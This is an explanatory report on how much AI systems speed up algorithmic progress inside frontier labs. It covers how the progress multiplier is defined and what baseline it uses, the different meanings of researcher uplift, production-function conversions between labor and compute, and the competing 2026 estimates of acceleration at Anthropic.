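# How much AI speeds up AI research inside frontier labs: estimating the progress multiplier

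## What the progress multiplier measures

Companies that build advanced AI systems also use them to research the next ones. AI agents write and debug code, launch experiments and help interpret the results. The AI research progress multiplier measures how much this help speeds up algorithmic progress, which means getting more capable AI from the same amount of computing power. A multiplier of 1 means the help makes no difference. At a multiplier of 2, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as its researchers would make in two weeks without AI.

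*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) builds a scenario of the near future around the progress multiplier. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain pulls ahead of its competitors partly because its AI systems speed up its research. Estimates of the multiplier's real value differ widely, in part because people have measured different things under similar names.

### The research loop

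AI research at a frontier lab, a company working at the leading edge of the field, runs in a cycle. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which involves writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. They run the experiments, then analyse the results to work out what to try next.

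Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn mathematics faster from training data with more worked solutions. She writes code to assemble the new data, trains one small model on it and another on the old data, and compares their scores on a set of test problems. If the model trained on the new data scores higher, she still has to judge whether the gain is real and whether it would hold in a much larger model. Then she decides whether to repeat the test at ten times the size, change the recipe, or drop the idea. Even running the experiment takes skill at large sizes, because someone has to spread it over many machines, watch for signs of failure, and step in when something goes wrong.

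*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to the scenario, divides these activities into experiment implementation and experiment selection. Implementation is coding, running and monitoring experiments. Selection is having ideas, ranking them and working out what a result implies, and skill at it is called research taste. AI systems have so far helped more with implementation.

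The same supplement sketches a typical month. One big training run takes up most of the company's compute. Teams share the rest, each doing about one small training run a week, and team members do even smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that work at the smallest size move up to a larger test, and those that still work go into the big run. But experiments, rather than the big run, may use most of the compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%. Either way, researchers spend part of the cycle waiting for machines, and an AI system that writes code in seconds does not by itself make an experiment finish sooner.

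### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

AI systems improve because companies use more computing power to train and run them, and because researchers find better ways to turn that computing power into capability. The second source is called algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues count changes of paradigm as part of it, such as the move from game-playing systems to large language models. It also includes better training data, which may account for much of the total, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

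Effective compute combines the two sources in one number by multiplying the training compute a company uses by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a company trains one model with 100 units of compute and a later one with 200 units, using methods that need only half as much compute for the same result, the later model would have required 400 units with the old methods, so effective compute has risen fourfold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the same arithmetic in its definition, and gives the team with the old methods about three months to adapt them to the larger compute budget.

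Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The Epoch AI essay's best guess for algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Together, the central figures imply that effective compute grows about fiftyfold a year. Because the two factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where algorithms supply 59% of the growth. That share would be 30% at the low end of the interval and 71% at the high end. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume about half, which is within this range, but the range is too wide to confirm their assumption.

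The uncertainty is partly a matter of definition, because saying that new methods reach "the same result" with less compute requires choosing a measure of results. One choice is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Cunningham and colleagues report that, by this measure, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is roughly 2.5-fold a year, far below Epoch AI's tenfold. Pretraining loss misses improvements made after pretraining, above all the training that teaches a model to reason through a problem before answering. For that reason, METR asked forecasters to imagine a panel of experts judging the relative economic value of two models, which would capture more of the improvements but can't be measured directly.

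### The definition and a worked example

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by comparing two versions of the leading AI project. In one, staff use AI to speed up algorithmic progress as they normally would, and in the other they may not. Neither version may significantly expand its compute. The multiplier is N if one week of algorithmic progress with the help of AIs newer than 2024 equals N weeks without it.

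In the early 2026 of the scenario, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI assistants, so N is 1.5. To see what this means in practice, assume that researchers without AI would halve the compute needed for a given capability every six months. With a multiplier of 1.5 they halve it every four months. Assume also that training compute grows fourfold a year in both cases. (The figures are chosen for easy arithmetic, with compute and algorithms contributing equally before AI helps.)

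| | Without AI help | With AI help, N = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a given capability halves every | 6 months | 4 months |
| Gain from better algorithms in a year | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| Growth in training compute in a year | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| Growth in effective compute in a year | 16-fold | 32-fold |
| Doublings of effective compute in a year | 4 | 5 |

The progress multiplier compares how long the same improvement takes with and without AI. If AI raises the yearly gain from algorithms from fourfold to eightfold, progress is 50% faster rather than twice as fast, because there are three doublings a year instead of two. A year of work with AI then achieves what would otherwise take eighteen months, and a research programme that would have taken twelve months takes eight, a third less time.

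Overall progress speeds up by less than algorithmic progress does. Effective compute doubles five times a year instead of four, an overall speedup of 1.25. If algorithms supply a share *s* of progress and compute growth does not change, a multiplier of *N* gives an overall speedup of *s*N + (1 − *s*). With a share of one half, a multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, and Kokotajlo and colleagues accordingly put the overall speedup at about 5 when OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10. A claim that "AI progress" has sped up by some factor is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies algorithmic or overall progress, since the two figures can differ by a factor of two.

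The progress multiplier covers all the time research takes, including the hours experiments spend running as well as the hours people spend thinking and coding. Measures of labor leave out the time spent waiting for experiments. For example, METR (2026) defines serial researcher uplift as the ratio of research output with AI to output without it, where output means code and other work by researchers. Converting such a ratio into a progress multiplier requires further assumptions about compute.

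### What "without AI" rules out

A literal ban on AI would stop most AI research, since the researchers study language models. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore let AI systems keep a "static role" in the comparison project. Staff may run experiments on AI systems, use a model to generate synthetic training data, and distil a large model into a smaller one by training the small model on the large one's outputs. They may not use AI to improve the training process or to think up, rank or carry out experiments. The aim is to remove AI only from the kind of work that human researchers do.

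It is sometimes hard to separate producing data from helping to design the training process. A model that writes a million practice problems in a format a researcher has designed is producing data. If it also suggests which kinds of problem would teach the most, it is helping with the design, and the comparison project would have to do without that suggestion. Both can happen within minutes of each other in an ordinary working session with an AI agent. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that their clarifications are inelegant and invite better ones.

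Kokotajlo and Lifland also use the same comparison project for every company. It has the staff and compute that OpenBrain would have if past growth had continued without research automation. The project with AI has the same staff and compute, plus the latest AI systems of the company being measured. If the comparison project instead had the company's current staff and compute, the multiplier could change even when the AI systems did not. For example, a company's AI systems might become good enough for it to dismiss most of its researchers. The few who remained would get very little done without AI, so the multiplier would rise sharply. A sudden delivery of chips could have a similar effect, because AI systems are better than people at using large amounts of compute.

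Fixing the baseline makes N depend more on the AI systems than on the company that owns them, which suits forecasting better than measurement. An employee surveyed about the speedup at her company probably imagines her own colleagues working without AI, rather than a hypothetical workforce extrapolated from past hiring. The two baselines give similar answers while companies keep hiring roughly as before, but the answers differ once automation begins to change how many researchers a company employs.

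The last condition is that neither project can expand its compute by much. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest allowing an expansion of perhaps 1%, enough to try out improved algorithms. If both projects could scale up freely, each would also improve by buying chips, and the comparison would mix that effect with the effect of AI assistance.

The separation works cleanly only if algorithms improve independently of scale, and they may not. Epoch AI discusses experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much compute. A company that had already adopted the transformer would therefore have seen its measured efficiency rise simply by training larger models. Companies do keep scaling up, so they get these gains whether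 or not AI helps their researchers. A multiplier calculated for frozen compute would then overstate how much AI speeds up measured algorithmic progress. The size of the correction is unclear, because the experiments were tiny by frontier standards and the study's estimates for frontier models extrapolate the pattern across five more orders of magnitude.

### Which AIs count as the baseline

"Without AI" is also ambiguous about which AIs the baseline excludes. The formal definition in *Takeoff Forecast* compares the newest AIs with those of 2024, so the baseline includes help from AIs of 2024 and earlier. The main text of *AI 2027* describes the same multiplier as a comparison with no AI use at all. In a survey, the team asked researchers about the speedup over a world without AIs newer than 2022. The panel beside the scenario on its website, which shows the multiplier rising over the story,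 apparently used 2023 as the cutoff.

The multiplier depends on the choice of baseline, so people who agree on all the facts can report different values. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab now works at 1.8 times the speed of researchers with no AI, and that AIs from 2022 did not speed up research, those from 2023 made it 5% faster and those from 2024 made it 20% faster. The multiplier is then 1.8 against the 2022 baseline, about 1.7 (1.8 ÷ 1.05) against 2023, and 1.5 (1.8 ÷ 1.2) against 2024.

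A recent baseline has the advantage that people find it easier to imagine losing the newest tools than to remember how they worked before they had any. The choice of baseline also made little difference as long as the early systems were of little use in research. It matters most when the multiplier is close to 1, because a gap of a few percentage points between two baselines can then be as large as the whole effect. It matters too for anyone who combines estimates from different sources into a trend, because a series that begins with answers about post-2022 AIs and continues with answers about post-2024 AIs will understate the growth of the multiplier.

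### A rate that nobody can observe

The multiplier describes speed at a given moment. Progress over a period is the sum of each multiplier times the time spent at it. A company that spends six months at a multiplier of 1.5 and six at a multiplier of 2 makes as much algorithmic progress in that year as it would in 9 + 12 = 21 months without AI help.

The multiplier is also a relative speed, so it can be high even when very little further progress is possible. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a multiplier that jumps to 100. If human researchers had been halving the cost of training a model like GPT-4 every year, the cost would now halve every 3.65 days, but not for long, because this kind of research runs into diminishing returns and eventually physical limits. If people would have reached those limits after five to ten years, AI-assisted researchers would reach them after 18 to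 37 days. The cost would then stop falling, even with the multiplier still at 100. Kokotajlo and Lifland deliberately leave the depletion of easy discoveries out of the multiplier and account for it separately. Forecasting capabilities therefore requires both the multiplier and the time that unaided researchers would take to reach the next goal. For very capable AI, the second quantity may not exist, because human researchers might never make some discoveries alone. For those discoveries the multiplier becomes infinite, a problem that Kokotajlo and Lifland say they do not know how to resolve.

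The progress multiplier can't be measured directly, because no frontier lab runs a copy of itself that does research without AI's help. Researchers have to infer it from what people inside the labs believe, from trials of individual tasks, or from the pace at which capabilities improve. Each method requires assumptions about how fast a lab would progress without that help.

Estimates of the multiplier remain uncertain even in hindsight. In 2026, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, reported that it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of the scenario. In the same update, it corrected its forecasting model, which had treated the current rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI. This assumption causes little error while the multiplier is near 1. Once AI contributes noticeably, the observed rate already includes its contribution,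 so adding an AI speedup to that rate counts the contribution twice.

### When progress feeds on itself

The multiplier attracts so much attention because AI is both a tool for AI research and its product. Better AI raises the multiplier, and a higher multiplier brings better algorithms sooner, which in turn improve AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that "decades of progress could happen in years" if each advance that speeds up research also makes the next one easier.

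A high multiplier is not sufficient for that. If N rose to 3 and stayed there, algorithms would improve three times as fast as before without any further acceleration. The outcome depends on whether N rises quickly enough, as AI improves, to outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues put the condition in terms of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. With human labor and compute held fixed, progress accelerates under its own power if

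*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is how strongly the rate of new discoveries responds to the stock of existing ones, *b* is how strongly that rate responds to AI capability, and *c* is how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms. The product *b* × *c* is the strength of the feedback loop through AI. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1 because discoveries get harder to make as they accumulate. If *a* were, say, 0.4 in AI research, *b* × *c* would have to be more than 0.6 for the two to sum to more than 1.

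Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They infer from engineers' reported speedups at AI companies that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived. They call this a back-of-the-envelope result, and any errors in the engineers' reports would affect it. They also find that the gain per point has been rising.

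Soon after the release of GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 people with outstanding records in general forecasting how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. They defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the general forecasters. If algorithms supply half of progress and compute stays on trend, tripling the speed of overall progress requires a multiplier of 5.

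Company policy now includes measures related to the multiplier. Anthropic has a warning threshold for when capabilities advance at twice their fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because AI is automating research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic has announced it may soon cross this threshold.

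## From faster researchers to faster progress

Much of the evidence about AI inside frontier labs concerns how much faster people work. Converting that into a progress multiplier requires a clear definition of "faster" and a formula for how labor and experiment compute combine. Estimates of how fast AI is improving can differ several-fold even among people who agree on how fast researchers work.

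### Four meanings of uplift

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff estimated their productivity gain from AI at about 4x. The figure appeared in the system card for its Mythos Preview model, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt objected that outsiders could not tell what kind of gain Anthropic meant. He distinguished four quantities that people call uplift.

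Serial labor acceleration is the factor by which everyone at the company would have to work faster, without AI, to achieve what they now achieve with it. At a factor of 4, the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and having its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Parallel labor acceleration is the factor by which the workforce would have to grow instead, keeping the same mix of skills and knowledge. Current work acceleration is how much longer the company's work last week would have taken without AI. People also sometimes quote the fraction of work done by AI, such as the share of code it wrote. This fraction is hard to define because people may spend hours learning enough about a problem to tell an AI what to do.

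The four measures can differ widely, as in a hypothetical lab with 100 researchers who each work 40 hours a week. Last week, each researcher spent 24 hours reading, thinking and talking to colleagues without help from AI, and 16 hours directing AI agents that produce code five times as fast as a person. Writing that code by hand would have taken 80 hours, so the whole week's work would have taken 104 hours without AI. Current work acceleration is therefore 104/40, or 2.6.

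But nobody would have written all that code by hand. Suppose that 44 hours' worth of it went into dashboards, extra charts and minor variants of experiments, which the researchers requested only because AI could write the code quickly. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume these extras contributed nothing to research. The useful work would then have taken a researcher without AI 60 hours. Fitting it into a 40-hour week would require working 1.5 times as fast, so the serial labor acceleration is 1.5.

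Extra staff are a poor substitute for extra speed, because they have to coordinate and some of their work overlaps. If doubling the staff would raise the lab's useful output by half, parallel labor acceleration is 2.

| Measure | The invented lab |
|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | 1.5 |
| Parallel labor acceleration | 2 |
| Current work acceleration | 2.6 |
| Speedup on coding alone | 5 |
| Share of code that AI wrote | 95% |

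All these figures describe the same week. Taking the last one to mean that people did a twentieth of the work could lead someone to mistakenly infer a speedup of 20, more than ten times the serial labor acceleration. Greenblatt warns against this inference, noting that, depending on how one counts, AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than a 10x serial acceleration.

Serial labor acceleration is the easiest of the four to put into a formula for research progress, because it expresses all the help from AI as additional human speed. Greenblatt guessed that it was about 1.55 at Anthropic at the time, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, but he had little confidence in either number.

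### How labor and experiment compute combine

Researchers who work 1.5 times as fast make discoveries less than 1.5 times as fast, because their experiments still need time on the company's chips. Economists represent this with a production function, a formula that calculates output from inputs. Here the output is the speed of algorithmic progress, and the inputs are labor, *L*, and experiment compute, *E*. Both inputs equal 1 for the lab without AI, so *L* = 4 means a serial labor acceleration of 4.

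The simplest production function in common use is the Cobb-Douglas function:

speed = *L*^*a* × *E*^(1 − *a*)

The exponent *a* measures how much labor matters. A 1% increase in labor raises the speed of progress by about *a*%. The exponents sum to 1, so doubling both labor and compute doubles the speed. With *a* = 0.5 and unchanged compute, four times the labor gives twice the speed, and a hundred times the labor gives ten times the speed. Each additional unit of labor contributes less than the one before, but a lab with the same chips could still reach any speed if it had enough labor, which implies that careful thought can replace almost any experiment.

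The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function is more general. It adds a parameter, *ρ* (rho), for how well one input can replace the other:

speed = (*w* × *E*^*ρ* + (1 − *w*) × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The weight *w* is the importance of compute. Economists usually describe substitution with the elasticity *σ* (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labor by *σ*%. When *σ* is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes and a shortage of one does little harm; when it is below 1, they are complements and the scarce input limits output. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When it is 0, the lab needs the inputs in fixed proportions, so more labor without more compute adds nothing.

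Suppose a project alternates between an hour of human work and an hour of waiting for an experiment. If the researchers work four times as fast, the human part shrinks to 15 minutes and the cycle takes 75 minutes instead of 120, so the project moves 1.6 times as fast. Even if they worked infinitely fast, they would still wait an hour for each result, so the project can never move more than twice as fast. This is the CES function with equal weights and *ρ* = −1, or *σ* = 0.5.

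The table below applies the formula with equal weights and fixed compute.

| *σ* | *ρ* | Speed with 4x labor | With 10x labor | With 30x labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.5 | none |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 32 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

The ceilings match those in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Davidson was told that economists' estimates of *ρ* run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Those estimates come from the wider economy, and AI research may be different. The ceiling also depends on how scarce compute is to begin with. If compute had a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the ceiling at *ρ* = −1 would be 4 instead of 2.

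The choice of function hardly matters for a fourfold labor speedup, since every row gives between 1.6 and 2.0, but at thirtyfold the highest figure is almost three times the lowest. Greenblatt thinks AI research is closer to Cobb-Douglas and expects his version to work for increases of less than about 30x.

### Greenblatt's conversion

Greenblatt gives labor an exponent of 0.55 and compute an exponent of 0.45:

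research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

If Anthropic's staff really were working four times as fast in the serial sense and compute were unchanged, the progress multiplier would be 4^0.55, or about 2.15.

Greenblatt attributes two thirds of overall progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. Overall progress would then be 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75 times as fast as without AI.

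By the same arithmetic, doubling overall progress would require algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. That would take a labor speedup of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3 times.

Greenblatt calls labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible" as well, and they change the results a good deal.

| Labor exponent | Algorithmic progress with 4x labor | Overall progress with 4x labor | Labor speedup that doubles overall progress |
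|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

A genuine 4x acceleration would already have more than doubled the pace of AI progress at an exponent of 0.7, and raised it by a third at 0.3. The conversion also shrinks small speedups to very little. In the invented lab, where AI produces code five times as fast as people do, a serial acceleration of 1.5 becomes a progress multiplier of 1.25 and an overall speedup of about 1.17.

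Greenblatt's exponents are judgments, and company budgets offer a partial check on them. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money efficiently, each input's exponent equals its share of spending, because the company would keep moving money from staff to chips as long as a dollar of chips bought more progress. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests a labor exponent closer to 0.3 than 0.55. But that cost presumably includes the final training run, and leaving it out would raise labor's share of research spending. Budgets also reflect managers' beliefs about the value of staff and chips, which may be wrong.

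### What a doubling requires

Anthropic uses a doubling of overall progress as its warning line for acceleration, so it matters how large a labor speedup is needed to reach it. The higher the required speedup, the less alarming a given report of faster work seems.

Greenblatt estimates that doubling overall progress requires a serial acceleration of about 5x, and by his account the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8x. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that a doubling would take uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe," or about 40x if the observed uplift was 4x. In Greenblatt's formula, a serial acceleration of 40x would make overall progress more than five times as fast. He suggests that the figures could be reconciled if the survey answers mostly captured a general impression and Anthropic meant only that the number in the survey might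 reach 40 by the time progress had doubled. Otherwise, he argues, Anthropic is relying on a model of AI progress that differs substantially from the public ones, and it should publish that model or let outsiders review it.

Modest changes to the assumptions are enough to produce all three numbers. If algorithms supply half of overall progress instead of two thirds, a doubling requires a progress multiplier of 3 instead of 2.5. With Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55, that requires a labor speedup of 7.4x, close to the AI Futures Project's 8x. With an exponent of 0.3, it requires 39x, close to Anthropic's apparent 40x. Pessimistic values for two parameters that nobody has measured well can therefore produce a figure of about 40x, though Anthropic may have reached it differently.

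Stronger complementarity would raise the labor requirement further. Suppose again that algorithms supply two thirds of progress, and use the CES function with equal weights. At *σ* = 0.67, doubling overall progress takes about 14 times the labor. At *σ* = 0.5, no amount of labor is enough, because doubling overall progress requires algorithmic progress to run 2.5 times as fast, and it can never run more than twice as fast.

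### Working backwards from progress to labor

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used that result to run the conversion in reverse, from the pace of progress to the speed of the researchers, in three steps.

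Cotra first estimates that for overall progress to have doubled, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain. She then assumes that labor and experiment compute matter about equally, so research speeds up by the square root of the labor speedup. Labor must therefore have sped up by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of 2 to 3.

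Cotra's last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, which happens sooner in a lab that makes discoveries faster. Hiring and chip purchases grew quickly enough to offset this at the old pace of progress but not at the new one, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the pace steady. She guesses that the labor speedup needed by November was about 10x, but says that substantially more or less is plausible.

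Cotra compares a 10x speedup in this sense to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. This is much more than giving each researcher nine assistants. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration by hiring any number of people.

#### Whether AI caused the doubling

The implied labor speedup is very sensitive to the overall speedup assumed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that METR would not be surprised by an acceleration from 1.3x to 3x, and that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They calculate that AI alone accounts for a speedup of 1.7x. Under Cotra's square rule, and if algorithms supply two thirds of progress, an overall speedup of 1.7x implies a labor speedup of about 4x, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI-driven speedups of 1.3x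 and 3x would imply labor speedups of about 2x and 16x.

Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7x speedup in overall progress is much more significant than employees becoming 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's conversion, a 1.7x labor speedup would make overall progress only a little over 20% faster.

The acceleration may also have a different cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up similarly once, in late 2025. If Anthropic just benefited later from large-scale training in reasoning, the doubling would be weak evidence of how fast its researchers work.

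#### Whether compute growth stayed the same

Cotra attributes the whole increase in research speed to labor and none of it to extra chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this is unlikely, because a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute. In Greenblatt's formula, making research 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labor if compute stays on its old path. If experiment compute rises above that path by the same factor as labor, 2.5 times as much of each is enough. In that case, Tadepalli concludes, less than half of the acceleration would be due to AI.

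This is mainly an argument about incentives, and published figures don't show whether Anthropic acted on them. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Tadepalli's argument depends on experiment compute having grown faster than before, but total spending also includes the chips that serve customers.

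AI agents also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (running AI models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. A lab that relies more on AI labor may therefore have less compute left for experiments than its purchases suggest.

If Tadepalli is right about Anthropic, the progress multiplier is lower than Cotra's reasoning implies, because the multiplier excludes progress from extra chips even when a lab bought them because its researchers had become faster.

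#### How quickly ideas get harder to find

A rough calculation shows that Cotra's correction, from a range of 4–9x to about 10x, could be much larger. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research staff and experiment compute have each been growing about threefold a year. In their model of steady growth, algorithms can keep improving 2.5 times as fast only if research effort also grows 2.5 times as fast. Effort would then have to multiply by 3^2.5, or about 16, every year. Hiring and chip purchases still supply a factor of 3, so AI has to supply a further factor of about 5.2. If labor and compute matter equally, the labor speedup from AI must rise by the square of that, which is about 27-fold a year, or roughly a third more each month.

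The required labor speedup would start at 6.25x, the square of 2.5, and pass 10x within two months and 30x within six. Cotra's estimate therefore fits a very recent AI-driven doubling, but the faster pace that METR measured lasted about a year. Perhaps AI caused little of the early acceleration, which is consistent with Cotra's summary of METR's findings, or easy discoveries run out more slowly over a few months than this model implies.

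Cotra sees some support for her estimate in informal reports from Anthropic staff of an uplift of about 12x. These reports are weaker evidence if the staff meant a different kind of uplift, since current work acceleration in the hypothetical lab was well above serial labor acceleration.

### What researchers say about more or less compute

Cotra squares the speedup in algorithmic progress to get the labor speedup because she gives labor and compute equal exponents. If labor's exponent were 0.3, a 2.5x speedup in algorithmic progress would imply a labor speedup of 21x instead of about 6x. One way to estimate the exponents is to ask researchers how their work would change with more or less compute.

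Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on two informal polls for *AI 2027*. In a Twitter poll with 185 respondents, the median answer was that ten times the compute would make research between 1.2 and 2 times as fast, towards the upper end of that range. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute, and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspected that these respondents' work needed less compute than frontier research does, so they guessed that a frontier lab with a tenth of its compute would work at 40% of its current speed.

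Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a very different guess from a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who said the programme would be perhaps five times as fast with ten times the compute.

Under a Cobb-Douglas function, each answer implies an exponent for compute. For example, if ten times the compute doubles the speed of research, the exponent is 0.30, because 10^0.30 is about 2.

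| Who answered | Compute | Research speed | Implied compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 Twitter respondents | 10x more | 1.2x to 2x | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| 6 AI safety researchers | 10x more | 1.18x | 0.07 |
| The same 6 researchers | 10x less | 0.6x | 0.22 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, for frontier labs | 10x less | 0.4x | 0.40 |
| Gemini researcher | 10x more | 5x | 0.70 |

The implied exponents range from 0.07 to 0.70, a wider range than Greenblatt considers plausible. The answers from people closest to frontier research deserve the most weight, and they suggest that compute matters more. But the highest figure comes from one person's offhand remark about a whole programme, while the polls asked people about their own research, and giving one researcher ten times the compute is different from giving a whole company ten times as much.

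The Slack poll also hints at complementarity, though six people are too few to establish it. Under Cobb-Douglas, someone who gains 18% from ten times the compute should lose about 15% from having a tenth of it, but the six researchers expected to lose 40%. A CES function with *σ* below 1 would produce this pattern, because a shortage of one complement reduces output more than an abundance of it raises output.

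In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated what would happen if everyone at the company worked 30 times as fast. Each researcher would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of experienced time. They had guessed that research would run at 40% of normal speed with a tenth of the compute, and from that they extrapolated to 22% with a thirtieth. The company would then make progress at 30 × 0.22 = 6.6 times its current speed, which they rounded to 7. Greenblatt's formula gives 6.5 for the same case, but the agreement adds little evidence because both numbers rest on the judgment of forecasters who follow each other's work.

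Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes March 2024 interviews about a more extreme case. The interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute grew as usual. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the answers put overall progress at about 1.5x to 20x, with a geometric mean of about 5x. Greenblatt's conversion gives 4.7x for the thirtyfold speed alone, so the typical answer leaves almost no benefit from the 30 copies, which suggests that the interviewees expected compute to limit research more tightly than Cobb-Douglas implies.

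However, the interviewees' answers were inconsistent. When asked about particular benefits, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs or choosing smaller experiments, they gave separate speedups whose product averaged about 14x.

### Estimates from company data

Economists usually estimate how easily one input can replace another from how companies respond to price changes. Over the past decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and labor are good substitutes, AI companies should have raised compute per employee more than in proportion to this change in relative price. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

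In the baseline version, research uses raw computing power. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. A company with more researchers could get by with less compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully or testing ideas at a smaller scale.

The alternative version accounts for experiments getting bigger as models do. A test that was informative for a small model may reveal little about one a thousand times larger, so Whitfill and Wu measure compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. The price of computing power fell over the decade, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero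 would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

The two estimates imply very different speedups. With equal weights on labor and compute, and compute fixed, ten times the labor would make research 4.6 times as fast at an elasticity of 2.58, and no faster at an elasticity of zero. The elasticity also affects whether progress could sustain its own acceleration. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, even unlimited AI labor can raise research effort only to a ceiling. Progress could then keep accelerating only if existing discoveries made new ones so much easier that human researchers could sustain the acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

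Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The ratio is also in doubt. The estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 implies that they used nine times as much compute as final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, but they hardly support a fixed ratio. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

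The baseline uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the estimated elasticity from strong substitution to none. That should not have happened if the baseline described research correctly. The change is some reason to think the scale of experiments matters, though a regression on 27 observations can't establish how much.

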